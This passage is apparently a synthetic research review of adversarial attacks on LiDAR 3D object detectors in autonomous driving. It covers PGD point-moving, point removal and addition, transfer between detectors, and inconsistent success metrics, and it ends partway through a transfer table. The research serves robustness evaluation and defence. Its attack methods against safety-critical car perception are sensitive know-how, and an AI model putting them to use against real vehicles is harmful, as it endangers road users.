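# Transfer of adversarial perturbations between LiDAR-based 3D object detectors, and the effect of attack parameters

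## LiDAR detectors, adversarial perturbations and measures of attack success

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light. Self-driving cars use it to map their surroundings in three dimensions, and a program called a 3D object detector finds the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in that map. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the detector's input that causes the detector to miss an object, misplace it or report one that does not exist. An attacker normally computes the perturbation using a particular detector, the source model. The perturbation transfers if it also degrades a different detector, the target model, that was not used to compute it.

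Transfer matters because carmakers are unlikely to release their detectors' weights, but attackers can download trained versions of many research detectors for free. Whether a perturbation transfers depends on how the two detectors process the laser points, on the attack settings and, to a surprising degree, on how researchers measure success.

### From laser pulses to boxes

A LiDAR sensor emits pulses of light and times their reflections. A reflection that returns after *t* seconds comes from a surface at a distance of *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR sensors, describes how the sensor sweeps its pulses across horizontal and vertical angles, so that each distance can be converted to a position in space. The result is a point cloud, a list of points that each have three coordinates and usually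 the intensity of the returning light. The points have no natural order, their number varies, and they are denser on nearby objects than on distant ones.

Cameras are cheaper than LiDAR sensors, but a single image gives little information about depth. *SECOND*, the 2018 paper that introduced the detector of the same name, reported that the best methods at the time reached about 90% average precision for detecting cars in the 2D image, but about 15% for locating them in 3D from images alone.

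A detector turns the point cloud into a list of boxes. Each box has a centre, a length, width and height, an orientation, a class such as "car" and a confidence score. To decide whether a box is right, evaluators compute its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box. IoU is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) requires an IoU above 0.7 for cars, which is a common and strict threshold. A box of the right size that sits 75 cm too far forward on a four-metre car has an IoU of 0.68 and counts as a miss. An attack can therefore succeed by lowering the confidence score or just by shifting the box slightly.

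### Families of detector

Detector designs differ mainly in how they handle irregular point clouds, since neural networks work most easily on regular grids.

Voxel-based detectors divide space into small 3D cells, called voxels, and compute features for each cell that contains points. SECOND runs its 3D convolutions (filters that combine neighbouring cells) only over occupied voxels, which greatly reduces computation because most of a street scene is empty. Voxel R-CNN adds a second pass that gathers voxel features inside each candidate bounding box. PointPillars, the standard pillar-based detector, instead groups the points above each patch of ground into a vertical column, so it needs only ordinary 2D convolutions.

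Point-based detectors process the points directly, without a grid. PointRCNN separates foreground points from background and generates candidate boxes from the foreground points. 3DSSD works from a sample of the points. *Multiscale Region-Based Convolutional Neural Networks for 3D Object Detection with LiDAR Sensors* explains that 3DSSD picks part of this sample by distance between learned features, which keeps more points on objects. The same paper notes that working point by point takes more computation and time. PV-RCNN uses both approaches, combining voxel features with features of selected key points.

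A one-stage detector predicts its final boxes directly, while a two-stage detector first proposes candidate regions and then refines them.

*A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022) is the broadest comparison of these designs under attack. Its eight detectors include two more voxel-based designs: Part-A², by far the largest, and PDV, which also uses the number of points inside a candidate box to set that box's confidence. The last column gives accuracy on undisturbed data as mean average precision (mAP), the standard summary across classes.

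| Detector | How points enter | Stages | Parameters (millions) | Clean mAP on KITTI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | voxels | one | 5.33 | 69.64 |
| Voxel R-CNN | voxels | two | 7.60 | 74.36 |
| PDV | voxels | two | 12.86 | 75.91 |
| Part-A² | voxels | two | 63.81 | 74.85 |
| PointPillars | pillars | one | 4.83 | 67.22 |
| PV-RCNN | voxels and points | two | 13.12 | 71.03 |
| 3DSSD | points | one | 2.61 | 71.48 |
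| PointRCNN | points | two | 4.04 | 72.62 |

The best and worst detectors differ by fewer than nine points on clean data, but by far more under attack. Many papers, including this one, classify pillar-based detectors as voxel-based. Separating the two is useful because PointPillars reacts to attacks quite differently from SECOND and related detectors.

### Moving, removing and adding points

An attacker who can edit a point cloud has three basic options: move points, remove them or add new ones. Moving is the easiest to write down. Let $X = \{p_1, \dots, p_N\}$ be the clean cloud and $G$ the true boxes. Training a detector means minimising a detection loss $L_{det}$, a number that shrinks as the predicted boxes approach the true ones. The attacker keeps the detector fixed and looks for displacements $\delta_i$ that make the loss as large as possible:

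$$\max_{\delta}\; L_{det}(X + \delta,\, G) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every point } i.$$

The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance any single point may move. Zhang and colleagues tried budgets from 0.5 cm to 10 cm and went no higher because larger budgets visibly deform the objects. Their version of the objective also penalizes the overall size of the displacement.

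The usual method for solving this problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). (The name comes from minimisation; here the method climbs the loss.) It starts by giving the points small random displacements. The attacker then runs the detector on the shifted cloud, computes the loss and works backwards through the network to obtain the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small movement of each point would raise the loss fastest. The points move a short step of size α that way. If a point has now strayed further than ε from where it started, the projection step returns it, in a straight line, to the nearest position within the budget. The cycle then repeats from the new positions. In symbols, with $g_i^t$ the normalised gradient for point *i* at step *t*,

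$$p_i^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(p_i^t + \alpha\, g_i^t\right), \qquad \Pi_\varepsilon(q) = \begin{cases} q & \text{if } \|q - p_i\| \le \varepsilon \\ p_i + \varepsilon\,\dfrac{q - p_i}{\|q - p_i\|} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Zhang and colleagues ran 40 steps with step size α = ε/30. With a budget ε of 10 cm, each step moves a point at most a third of a centimetre. Forty full steps in the same direction would move a point 13.3 cm, so the projection is needed to keep it within the budget. Single-step and momentum variants change the update rule but keep the same objective. Gradients are less informative for detectors that average the points in a voxel, because all the points in a voxel receive the same gradient.

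To remove points, the attacker scores each one by the size of its gradient, because the loss should be most sensitive where the gradient is large. The attacker then deletes the highest-scoring points and recomputes the scores before deleting more. Zhang and colleagues removed up to 2% of the cloud over ten rounds. To add points, they placed new ones at the highest-scoring locations and used the same gradient updates to shift only the new points. They added 164 points per scan on one dataset and 500 on another.

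The sizes of these perturbations are hard to compare. The Chamfer distance is one attempt at a common scale. It takes the average distance from each point in one cloud to its nearest neighbour in the other, and sums the averages for both directions. Zhang and colleagues' strongest attack that moved points had an average Chamfer distance of 0.0127, compared with 0.0291 for removing points and 0.0004 for adding them. Adding points may look like a weak attack partly because the attacker added so few.

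All three are edits to data. A real sensor fires only along fixed directions, so, as Tu and colleagues point out, an arbitrary point cloud may be one that no LiDAR could produce. Physical attacks either fire lasers at the sensor to inject false points or put an adversarial object in the scene. To design such an object, the attacker optimises its shape and simulates where the laser beams would strike it.

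### What the attacker can see

A white-box attack uses the target model's weights and gradients. A transfer attack computes the perturbation entirely on a source model, then applies it to the target without using any feedback from it. A query attack has no access to the target's weights, but runs the target repeatedly and uses its outputs to adjust the perturbation. Researchers call both transfer and query attacks "black-box", although only query attacks require repeated access to the target and its outputs.

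Tu and colleagues used a query attack because some of their detectors convert points to a grid in a way that blocks gradients. Their genetic algorithm keeps a population of 16 candidate shapes, scores each by the target's response, preserves the best and builds new candidates from the successful ones. The "black-box" mode in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is also a query attack, but it takes each step from a source model's gradient and accepts the step only if the loss on the target improves. Its results are therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could do without querying the target. The paper also reports a genuine transfer test in a separate comparison.

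Transfer also has two senses. In cross-model transfer, a perturbation computed for one detector is tested on another in the same scene. Zhang and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each scan and showed the altered scan to other detectors, so their design does not test whether the same displacements would work in other scenes. In cross-scene transfer, the perturbation itself is reused. Tu and colleagues optimised a single rooftop object over 6,864 vehicles in a training set and tested it on 6,544 others. This makes the object a universal perturbation, meaning one change, or one rule for producing a change, that applies to many scenes. They also tested such objects on other detectors, which combines both kinds of transfer.

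*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) runs separate tests for detectors and for datasets, using maps of the regions a detector is most sensitive to. A change of dataset can also mean that the source and target models were trained on different datasets, which is what Zhang and colleagues call a cross-domain attack.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from three public driving datasets. KITTI, the oldest, uses one 64-beam sensor and has 7,481 labelled scans, which researchers commonly split into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. Its labels cover only objects in the front camera's view, which are graded as easy, moderate or hard. The Waymo Open Dataset is much larger, with 158,361 training scans and 40,077 validation scans. It combines data from five LiDAR sensors, and its labels cover objects all around the vehicle. nuScenes uses a 32-beam sensor, so its point clouds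 are sparser.

These differences matter when comparing results. When an object returns few points, the attacker has fewer to move, but the detector also has fewer to use. A budget of 10 cm or 2% of the points may therefore have different effects on two sensors.

### Counting success

Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that a reported box matches. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number for each class, and mAP is the mean of those numbers over all classes.

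The most common measure of an attack's effect is the mAP ratio, which is mAP under attack divided by mAP on clean data. A lower ratio means a stronger attack. Zhang and colleagues used PGD with a 10 cm budget to reduce PointPillars from 67.22 to 4.90 mAP, a ratio of about 7.3% and a relative drop of about 92.7%. (The paper's text gives the ratio as 72.82%, evidently a misplaced decimal point, since its table gives 7.28%.) The absolute drop is 62.3 points, which could be mistaken for either percentage. In a milder case, *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework for testing robustness, reports that a black-box attack reduced SECOND from 70.43 to 52.51 mAP on KITTI, a ratio of 74.6% and a relative drop of 25.4%.

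"Attack success rate" (ASR) sounds more concrete and is in fact less so, because papers define it in incompatible ways. Cheng and colleagues define it as the relative drop in precision,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{p_o - p_a}{p_o},$$

where $p_o$ is the original precision and $p_a$ the precision under attack. On that definition the PointPillars result above would be an ASR of 92.7%. Tu and colleagues count vehicles: a success is one that the detector found before the attack and failed to find afterwards. The two cannot be converted into each other. An attack that conjures up phantom cars lowers precision without hiding a single real one, and only the first definition registers it.

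The same ASR formula can give very different results for full 3D boxes and for the bird's-eye view, which ignores height, so vertical errors don't count. Cheng and colleagues computed ASR both ways. For the same optimised object on the PointPillars detector, it was 44.26% in 3D and 23.58% in the bird's-eye view.

A success rate based on counting objects also depends on how it treats objects the detector missed before the attack. Suppose a test set holds 100 cars and the detector finds 80 of them on clean data. Under attack it misses 50, the original 20 plus 30 more. Dividing all misses by all cars gives a success rate of 50%. Excluding the 20 cars it never found gives 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. Dividing the 30 new misses by all 100 cars gives 30%. Under the first rule, an attack that changed nothing would still score 20%, and it would score 40% against a detector that misses 40 cars on clean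 data, so the rule makes weak detectors look easy to fool.

Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, exclude such objects for this reason. They also broaden the definition of success by counting a correctly classified object as lost if its confidence falls below 0.15. On Waymo, their success rate differed from the standard one by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with up to 0.07 when the cut-off was 0.20. This supports the choice of 0.15, but it is weaker evidence that the exclusion makes no difference, because the comparison was designed to test cut-offs and covers only one dataset.

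### What a transfer claim needs

To show that a perturbation transfers, a study must compute and select it without using the target's weights, gradients or outputs. Targets that meet this condition can still differ from the source to varying degrees. Tu and colleagues tested transfer between two copies of one detector that differed only in their random training seed, and also between detectors that represent points in different ways. Success between copies is useful to an attacker who already knows the target's architecture, but only success between different representations gives much evidence about an unknown detector.

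The study also needs white-box results for comparison, because a transferred result is hard to interpret alone. Suppose a transferred perturbation leaves its target with an mAP ratio of 75%. In the tests of Zhang and colleagues at 10 cm, the white-box attack left SECOND with 70.80%, so the transferred perturbation would be nearly as effective. The white-box attack left PointPillars with 7.28%, so there the transferred perturbation would be far less effective. The study should also report the white-box result on the source detector, since a perturbation that barely works on the detector it was made for is a poor test of transfer. A transferred perturbation may do more damage than the white-box attack if the attack method is poorly suited to the target.

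The last requirement is a baseline, an unoptimised change of the same size or shape. For moved points the natural choice is random noise within the same budget, and for objects it is the plain starting shape. Cheng and colleagues put an ordinary sphere on the roofs of cars in KITTI, and the 3D precision of PointPillars fell by 26.29%. A shape optimised with full access to the detector lowered it by 44.26%, so more than half of that drop required no optimisation. For Voxel R-CNN, the sphere lowered precision by 11.16% and the optimised shape by 29.83%, so optimisation accounted for most of the drop.

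## How a detector's point encoding changes the effect of a perturbation

SECOND and PointPillars are almost equally accurate on clean KITTI data, yet the 10 cm PGD attack that nearly disables PointPillars leaves SECOND with most of its mAP. Much of that gap seems to come from the encoding, the first stage of a detector, which converts LiDAR points into the numbers the network processes. The encoding determines how much a small movement of the points affects the detector and how well the attacker's gradient predicts that effect. If the gradient is misleading, the detector can look robust when it is not.

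### One gradient for every point in a voxel

Most leading voxel-based detectors, according to Zhang and colleagues, describe each occupied voxel by the mean of its points. For a voxel *V* that holds $N_V$ points,

$$f_V = \frac{1}{N_V}\sum_{p_i \in V} p_i .$$

As long as a point stays in its voxel, it can affect the detection loss only through this mean. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{det}}{\partial p_i} = \frac{1}{N_V}\,\frac{\partial L_{det}}{\partial f_V}.$$

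The right-hand side does not depend on *i*, so every point in the voxel has the same gradient, and each PGD step moves them all in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this weakens the attack because the attacker cannot choose how each point moves, but that is true only when points change voxels. If every point stays in its voxel, moving them together is the attacker's best option, because the mean can shift by at most ε and reaches that limit only if every point moves the full distance in the same direction. Near a voxel's walls, it might help to move one point across and hold another back, which a shared gradient does not allow.

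The same formula affects attacks that remove the points with the largest gradients. All points in a voxel have gradients of the same size, and the factor $1/N_V$ makes those gradients smaller in voxels with more points.

The problem also arises outside security. *Adaptive LiDAR Scanning* (2025), which trains a network to choose where a sensor should scan, found that ordinary voxelisation stopped gradients of the detection loss from reaching that network. Its workaround gives each point a scaled copy of the gradient at the nearest voxel centre. This restores a training signal, but points nearest the same centre still share it.

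### What happens when a point leaves its voxel

SECOND's voxels measure 5 cm by 5 cm horizontally and 10 cm vertically. Suppose the voxel between 10 and 15 cm along one horizontal axis holds two points, at 11 and 14 cm, so their mean is 12.5 cm. Suppose also that the gradient points forwards along this axis.

A 2 cm shift moves the point at 14 cm to 16 cm, which is in the next voxel. Only the other point remains, and it moves from 11 cm to 13 cm. The mean therefore rises from 12.5 cm to 13 cm, a quarter of the intended 2 cm increase. If the next voxel was empty, it is now occupied, so the network runs a convolution there that it did not run when the attacker computed the gradient.

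With the full 10 cm budget, the points land at 21 and 24 cm. Their old voxel is now empty, and both fall in the voxel between 20 and 25 cm, with their mean of 22.5 cm at its center. The detector receives an ordinary voxel two cells further along. If points are spread evenly, a shift of *d* cm along this axis moves a fraction *d*/5 of them into another voxel when *d* is less than 5, and all of them when *d* is 5 or more.

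An experimenter can instead keep the old assignment, so that the original voxel stays in place but takes the value 22.5 cm, which is 7.5 cm beyond the voxel's boundary. Even so, this may do little harm, because sparse convolutions also use the positions of the occupied voxels, which still follow the object's shape. In practice an attacker cannot keep the old assignment, because a working detector assigns the points it receives to voxels afresh.

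Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on SECOND. They also tried moving every point opposite to the direction the attack had computed, then re-voxelising. The table gives the mAP ratio under PGD, in per cent.

| Budget ε | 0.5 cm | 1 cm | 3 cm | 5 cm | 7 cm | 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old voxels kept | 99.98 | 99.60 | 99.47 | 99.35 | 99.20 | 98.63 |
| Re-voxelised | 99.63 | 101.26 | 99.71 | 101.78 | 103.19 | 93.77 |
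| Re-voxelised, direction reversed | 99.58 | 97.67 | 95.12 | 91.95 | 85.74 | 70.80 |

Changing the voxels' values without changing their positions has almost no effect. With re-voxelisation, the attack at 7 cm makes SECOND slightly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that re-voxelisation breaks up the pattern the attack creates.

In the last row, reversing the direction makes detection much worse, even though it moves the points the way that should *reduce* the loss and would improve detection if the gradient were a good guide. The single-step and momentum attacks behave similarly. At 10 cm, reversal lowers the ratio from 91.58% to 83.03% for the single-step attack and from 92.00% to 82.40% for the momentum attack. Zhang and colleagues found this by trial and offer no derivation. They saw similar results on Voxel R-CNN and Part-A², and used reversal in their later tests of voxel-based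 detectors.

The 70.80% figure is therefore the best result among a few variants of one attack, and a better attack could well lower it. The ablation also doesn't include random movements of up to 10 cm, which might account for some of the damage.

Voxel size supports the explanation. Zhang and colleagues repeated the 10 cm attack on versions of SECOND with larger voxels.

| Horizontal voxel size | mAP ratio, computed direction (%) | mAP ratio, reversed direction (%) |
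|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 93.77 | 70.80 |
| 10 cm | 101.10 | 74.23 |
| 16 cm | 93.61 | 97.37 |
| 20 cm | 89.55 | 101.78 |

The more damaging direction changes between voxel sizes of 10 and 16 cm, as the voxel becomes wider than the budget. In a 20 cm voxel, half of an evenly spread set of points would stay inside after a 10 cm shift along one axis, so the gradient is somewhat informative again. The table doesn't show that large voxels are safer, even though the worst result at 20 cm is 89.55%, because the attack differs at each voxel size and works poorly in both directions at 16 cm.

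### Why a weak white-box attack does not prove robustness

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described the same problem in image classifiers. It examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference whose creators claimed they could withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, wrong or otherwise unusable, so the attacks failed to find harmful inputs that still existed. One cause was "shattered" gradients, which come from operations with no useful derivative. Assigning a point to a voxel is such an operation, although SECOND's designers chose it for speed and not as a defence.

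*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes it as a warning sign when black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail. SECOND shows a milder form of this pattern. It keeps 49.77% of its mAP under a perturbation computed on PointRCNN, compared with 70.80% under a white-box attack computed on SECOND itself. Zhang and colleagues decline to conclude that voxel-based detectors are more robust.

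The clearest demonstration comes from a neighbouring task. Tao, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network*, attacked networks that use the same kind of sparse convolution as SECOND, mainly for segmentation, which means labelling every point. Let *o*(*x*) be 1 if voxel *x* contains a point and 0 if it is empty. The output of a sparse convolution at *x* is then

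$$f'(x) = o(x)\sum_u W_u\, f(x+u),$$

where the $W_u$ are learned weights for neighbouring voxels. When a point *p* moves, the product rule gives two terms:

$$\frac{\partial f'(x)}{\partial p} = o(x)\sum_u W_u \frac{\partial f(x+u)}{\partial p} \;+\; \frac{\partial o(x)}{\partial p}\sum_u W_u\, f(x+u).$$

An ordinary attack treats *o* as fixed and drops the second term, so it does not account for voxels filling or emptying. Tao and colleagues call the result a lagged gradient because it is computed for a network structure that changes as soon as the points move.

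Occupancy jumps between 0 and 1, so its exact derivative isn't useful either. Tao and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation. Each nearby point gets a score $r_i$, which is close to 1 at the voxel's centre and falls steeply at its walls, and the approximate occupancy is $1-\prod_i (1-r_i)$. This is near 1 if at least one point is well inside the voxel. The attack also includes empty voxels that a point might enter on its next step, which increases the number of voxels by about half.

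The next table shows the effect on mean IoU, the overlap between predicted and true labels averaged over classes. ScanNet contains indoor scans, and SemanticKITTI adds point labels to KITTI street scans. The budget here limits movement along each axis separately.

| Test | Undisturbed | Random movement | Ordinary gradient | Occupancy-aware gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScanNet, 1 cm | 72.22 | 70.07 | 55.51 | 11.51 |
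| ScanNet, 2 cm | 72.22 | 57.30 | 38.65 | 5.76 |
| SemanticKITTI, 1 cm | 66.91 | 64.71 | 36.93 | 31.16 |
| SemanticKITTI, 10 cm | 66.91 | 8.74 | 5.26 | 3.96 |

Testing with only the ordinary attack would overestimate the network's robustness on ScanNet. With a 1 cm budget, that attack leaves the network with a score of 55.51, but another attack can reduce the score to 11.51.

The occupancy-aware attack gains much less on SemanticKITTI's street scans than on ScanNet's indoor scans. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the voxel features, which include point coordinates on SemanticKITTI but only colour on ScanNet. Coordinates already make the ordinary gradient fairly informative. Tao and colleagues did not test detectors, but SECOND also uses coordinates, so an occupancy-aware attack on it might gain less than the ScanNet figures suggest.

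On ScanNet, where the voxels are 2 cm wide, moving points randomly has little effect at 1 cm but reduces the score to 15.58 at 5 cm. Once points can move by the width of a voxel, they can end up in any of the 26 surrounding voxels, and randomly changing which voxels are occupied causes much of the drop in score.

A later extension of the method, *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* (2022), points out that making the convolutions differentiable is not enough, because the gradient also breaks where points are assigned to voxels and where voxel outputs are mapped back to points. The first break also occurs in box detectors, but the second need not, because they don't have to label each point.

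### Why PointPillars is so sensitive to movement

PointPillars differs from SECOND in three ways that might matter. Its cells are large vertical columns (pillars), it has no 3D convolutions, and it describes each point in more detail. Besides the point's coordinates and intensity, it records the point's offsets from the pillar's centre and from the mean position of the points in the pillar.

Zhang and colleagues first varied the pillar width from 8 to 20 cm. At a 10 cm budget, the mAP ratio stayed between 1.76% and 7.53%, with no consistent trend. They then removed the offsets.

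| Features of each point | mAP ratio at 5 cm (%) | mAP ratio at 10 cm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates and intensity only | 83.77 | 64.25 |
| With offset from the points' mean | 49.65 | 25.24 |
| With offset from the pillar's centre | 36.50 | 11.59 |
| With both offsets | 32.86 | 7.28 |

Without the offsets, PointPillars does nearly as well as SECOND. This version still has no 3D convolutions, so their absence cannot be the main cause either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the offsets are the cause.

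Scale is a likely reason. A point's absolute coordinates range over tens of metres, so moving the point 10 cm hardly changes them. Its offset from the centre of a 16 cm pillar runs only from −8 to +8 cm along each horizontal axis, so a 10 cm movement inside the pillar covers more than half of that range. The offset from the centre does more harm than the offset from the mean, possibly because when all the points in a pillar move together without leaving it, their offsets from the centre change but their offsets from their own mean don't.

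The offsets may give the attacker a better gradient as well as making the detector more sensitive, and the ablation cannot rule this out. If they do, some of the 64.25% reflects a weak attack, as SECOND's 70.80% probably does. One could test this directly by taking perturbations that succeed against the full encoding and applying them to the stripped version.

PV-RCNN, the hybrid design, keeps 49.80% of its mAP at 10 cm, between the purely voxel-based detectors (61.61% to 80.24%) and the two point-based ones (19.07% for 3DSSD and 14.44% for PointRCNN). Zhang and colleagues attribute its lower score to the mixed representation. But its point features may also let the attacker bypass the averaging.

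*LiDAR-SHIELD* also found SECOND more robust than PointPillars, using the same 40 steps and step size. At 10 cm on KITTI, SECOND kept 65.48% of its mAP and PointPillars kept 10.59%. On 3,000 frames from CARLA, a driving simulator, they kept 73.21% and 3.46%. However, its description of the attack doesn't mention reversing the direction, and SECOND kept 93.77% under the ordinary direction in the tests of Zhang and colleagues. Either *LiDAR-SHIELD*'s code reverses the direction, or the odd behaviour of SECOND's gradient depends on details of the implementation.

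### The opposite ranking

Chandorkar and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in July 2026. They attacked two voxel-based detectors, CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D, and two pillar-based ones, PillarNeSt and PointPillars. CenterPoint locates objects by predicting a map of their centres, while FocalFormer3D uses a transformer to look again for objects it is likely to miss. PillarNeSt is a modern design with a network pre-trained on images, and PointPillars is older. The table gives the percentage of its average precision (AP) that each detector loses on nuScenes cars.

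| White-box attack | CenterPoint | FocalFormer3D | PillarNeSt | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving points | 65.5 | 38.9 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Adding points | 3.9 | 7.8 | 32.2 | 85.4 |
| Removing points | 15.1 | 20.6 | 24.6 | 25.9 |
| Targeting internal features | 16.6 | 17.5 | 8.0 | 8.6 |

The last attack suppresses the features that contribute most to detection and amplifies the others. On Waymo, moving points reduces the four detectors' car AP by 91.0%, 88.5%, 18.6% and 9.4%, in the same order. Chandorkar and colleagues argue that voxel-based detectors rely on fine geometric detail, which small movements destroy. Pillars blur that detail, but a few added points can corrupt a whole column.

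A third study, *Adversarial Obstacle Generation Against LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection* (2024), does not fully support either ranking. It simulates fake obstacles that an attacker could create by firing laser pulses at the sensor. It builds each obstacle from a sparse set of points, then adjusts each point along its laser beam. Voxel-based detectors were more vulnerable than point-based ones, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found for moved points. In the paper's main example, the attack used only 20 points to make PV-RCNN report a fake car, with an average success rate of 89%, although PV-RCNN is a voxel-point hybrid.

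### Why the rankings disagree

The choice of detectors explains only part of the disagreement, because PointPillars appears in both of the larger studies. When its points are moved, PointPillars loses 93% of its mAP in the tests of Zhang and colleagues but only 10% of its car AP in those of Chandorkar and colleagues. When points are added, it loses only 10.20% of its mAP in the former but most of its car AP in the latter. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, PointPillars also withstands added points better than SECOND does (75.83% against 65.28% on KITTI, with movements of up to 50 cm).

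Differences between datasets cannot fully explain the disagreement either. Zhang and colleagues found similar rankings on both KITTI and Waymo, and Chandorkar and colleagues found the same order for moved points on both nuScenes and Waymo. The two studies therefore disagree even on Waymo, which both used.

The attacks pursue different goals, which probably matters more. PGD, as Zhang and colleagues use it, raises the whole detection loss and produces both missed objects and false boxes. Chandorkar and colleagues move, add and remove points with an attack called IoU-S, which lowers the detector's confidence, defined as

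$$\text{confidence} = \sqrt{P_{\text{class}} \times \text{IoU}_{\text{score}}},$$

where $P_{\text{class}}$ is the predicted probability of the class and $\text{IoU}_{\text{score}}$ is the detector's estimate of how well its box fits. Average precision depends on the order of the boxes by confidence. An attack that lowered every confidence by the same factor would leave that order, and so the AP, unchanged unless some boxes fell below the detector's cut-off. A small loss of AP under IoU-S is therefore weak evidence that PointPillars would survive an attack on its full loss.

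Chandorkar and colleagues also chose their attacks so that at least one would exploit each detector's weaknesses. They expected adding points to work best against pillar-based detectors and moving points to work best against voxel-based ones. The results confirm those expectations, but attacks chosen this way cannot give a neutral ranking of architectures. The paper lists the attack budgets in its appendix, not in the results table, so the table's percentages should not be read as the effect of a 10 cm movement or of the 164 added points that Zhang and colleagues used on KITTI.

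Training could also matter. Chandorkar and colleagues trained PointPillars from scratch and acknowledge that their settings may not be optimal. Its clean mAP on nuScenes was 35.9, compared with 58.0 to 70.5 for the other detectors. A detector that finds mostly easy objects has fewer borderline detections to lose. Removing two offsets changes the result for PointPillars from 7.28% to 64.25%, so a perturbation may affect two detectors with the same name very differently if their encodings differ.

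The ranking of detectors also depends on the measure. When the perturbation moves points on nuScenes, CenterPoint loses more car AP than FocalFormer3D, but FocalFormer3D loses more confidence (59.2% against 41.8%). For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, adding points causes the largest loss in PillarNeSt (54.8%), compared with 36.5% in PointPillars.

The two studies reach opposite conclusions about sensor resolution. Zhang and colleagues found that PDV kept 61.61% of its mAP on KITTI and 84.37% on Waymo, and inferred that denser point clouds make detectors more robust. Chandorkar and colleagues found that moving points degraded both voxel-based detectors more on Waymo than on nuScenes, and argue that dense clouds give an attacker more to manipulate. They also found that nearby objects, which return more points, were no safer from this attack than distant ones.

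The gap between nuScenes and Waymo may also be due to their scoring rules. The standard nuScenes metric matches boxes by the distance between their centres and accepts errors of up to 4 m at its loosest threshold, while Waymo requires a high IoU. A box that an attack has shifted by 75 cm can count as correct under most of the nuScenes thresholds but fail on Waymo.

To create a fake obstacle, an attacker places points in empty space to make the detector report an object there, and does not need to destroy the shape of an existing one. With only 20 points on a car-sized obstacle, most occupied voxels would probably hold a single point. The mean in such a voxel is the point itself, so the point has its own gradient rather than the shared gradient that hampers attacks on dense objects.

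### Shared weakness and transfer

Moving points harms both CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D, but Chandorkar and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each detector. Their results therefore show that the two detectors share a type of weakness, but not that one perturbation would work against both.

The difference is easiest to see for a small movement. Suppose an attacker moves each point a distance ε along its gradient on source model *A*. The loss of target model *B* then changes by approximately

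$$\Delta L_B \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \|g_{B,i}\| \cos\theta_i,$$

where $g_{B,i}$ is the target's gradient at point *i* and $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two detectors' gradients there. In a white-box attack on *B*, every cosine is 1. Two detectors can both have large gradients, and so both be easy to attack directly, while the cosines average out to zero. When points cross voxel walls, even this approximation breaks down.

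In tests by Zhang and colleagues, PointRCNN, 3DSSD and PointPillars were each affected most by white-box attacks, whose perturbations were computed on the same detector. But PointPillars kept more than 80% of its mAP against perturbations computed on either of the other two.

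## Transfer of moved, removed and added points between detectors

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest test of transfer between LiDAR detectors. They attacked the scans of the KITTI validation set using each of their eight detectors in turn as the source model, then ran all eight on the altered scans. They did this separately for moved, removed and added points, which gave three eight-by-eight tables of mAP ratios. Each table has eight white-box results, where the source and target are the same detector, and 56 transfer results.

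Each table uses a single budget. PGD moved points by up to 10 cm, the removal attack deleted 2% of the points, and the third attack added 164 points and shifted each by up to 30 cm. PGD needs the true boxes to compute its loss. The paper describes its transfer attacks as working without known boxes, but does not explain what replaced them. If the attacks used KITTI's labels, they assume an attacker who knows exactly where every object is.

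The study first appeared in 2022 and came out in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2024. Its detectors date from 2018 to 2022. Three evaluations from 2026 add little evidence on transfer. Chandorkar and colleagues attacked newer detectors but did not test one detector's perturbation on another. *LiDAR-SHIELD* has no transfer tests, and *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* tests transfer only between SECOND and PointPillars.

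The table below summarises the three matrices as mAP ratios, in per cent. "Own" is the white-box result. "Source" is the average for the other seven detectors under perturbations computed on the detector in that row. "Target" is the average for that detector under perturbations computed on the other seven.

| Detector | Moved: own | Moved: source | Moved: target | Removed: own | Removed: source | Removed: target | Added: own | Added: source | Added: target |
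|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 70.8 | 82.3 | 64.9 | 67.9 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 85.5 | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 80.2 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 63.8 | 61.6 | 91.5 | 88.0 | 89.1 |
| PDV | 61.6 | 68.2 | 76.1 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 62.7 | 64.1 | 71.0 | 91.3 |
| Part-A² | 75.1 | 83.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 65.0 | 60.9 | 92.6 | 89.8 | 90.1 |
| PointPillars | 7.3 | 68.5 | 87.9 | 65.1 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 89.8 | 94.4 | 86.2 |
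| PV-RCNN | 48.0 | 71.5 | 65.7 | 63.2 | 58.7 | 63.4 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.4 |
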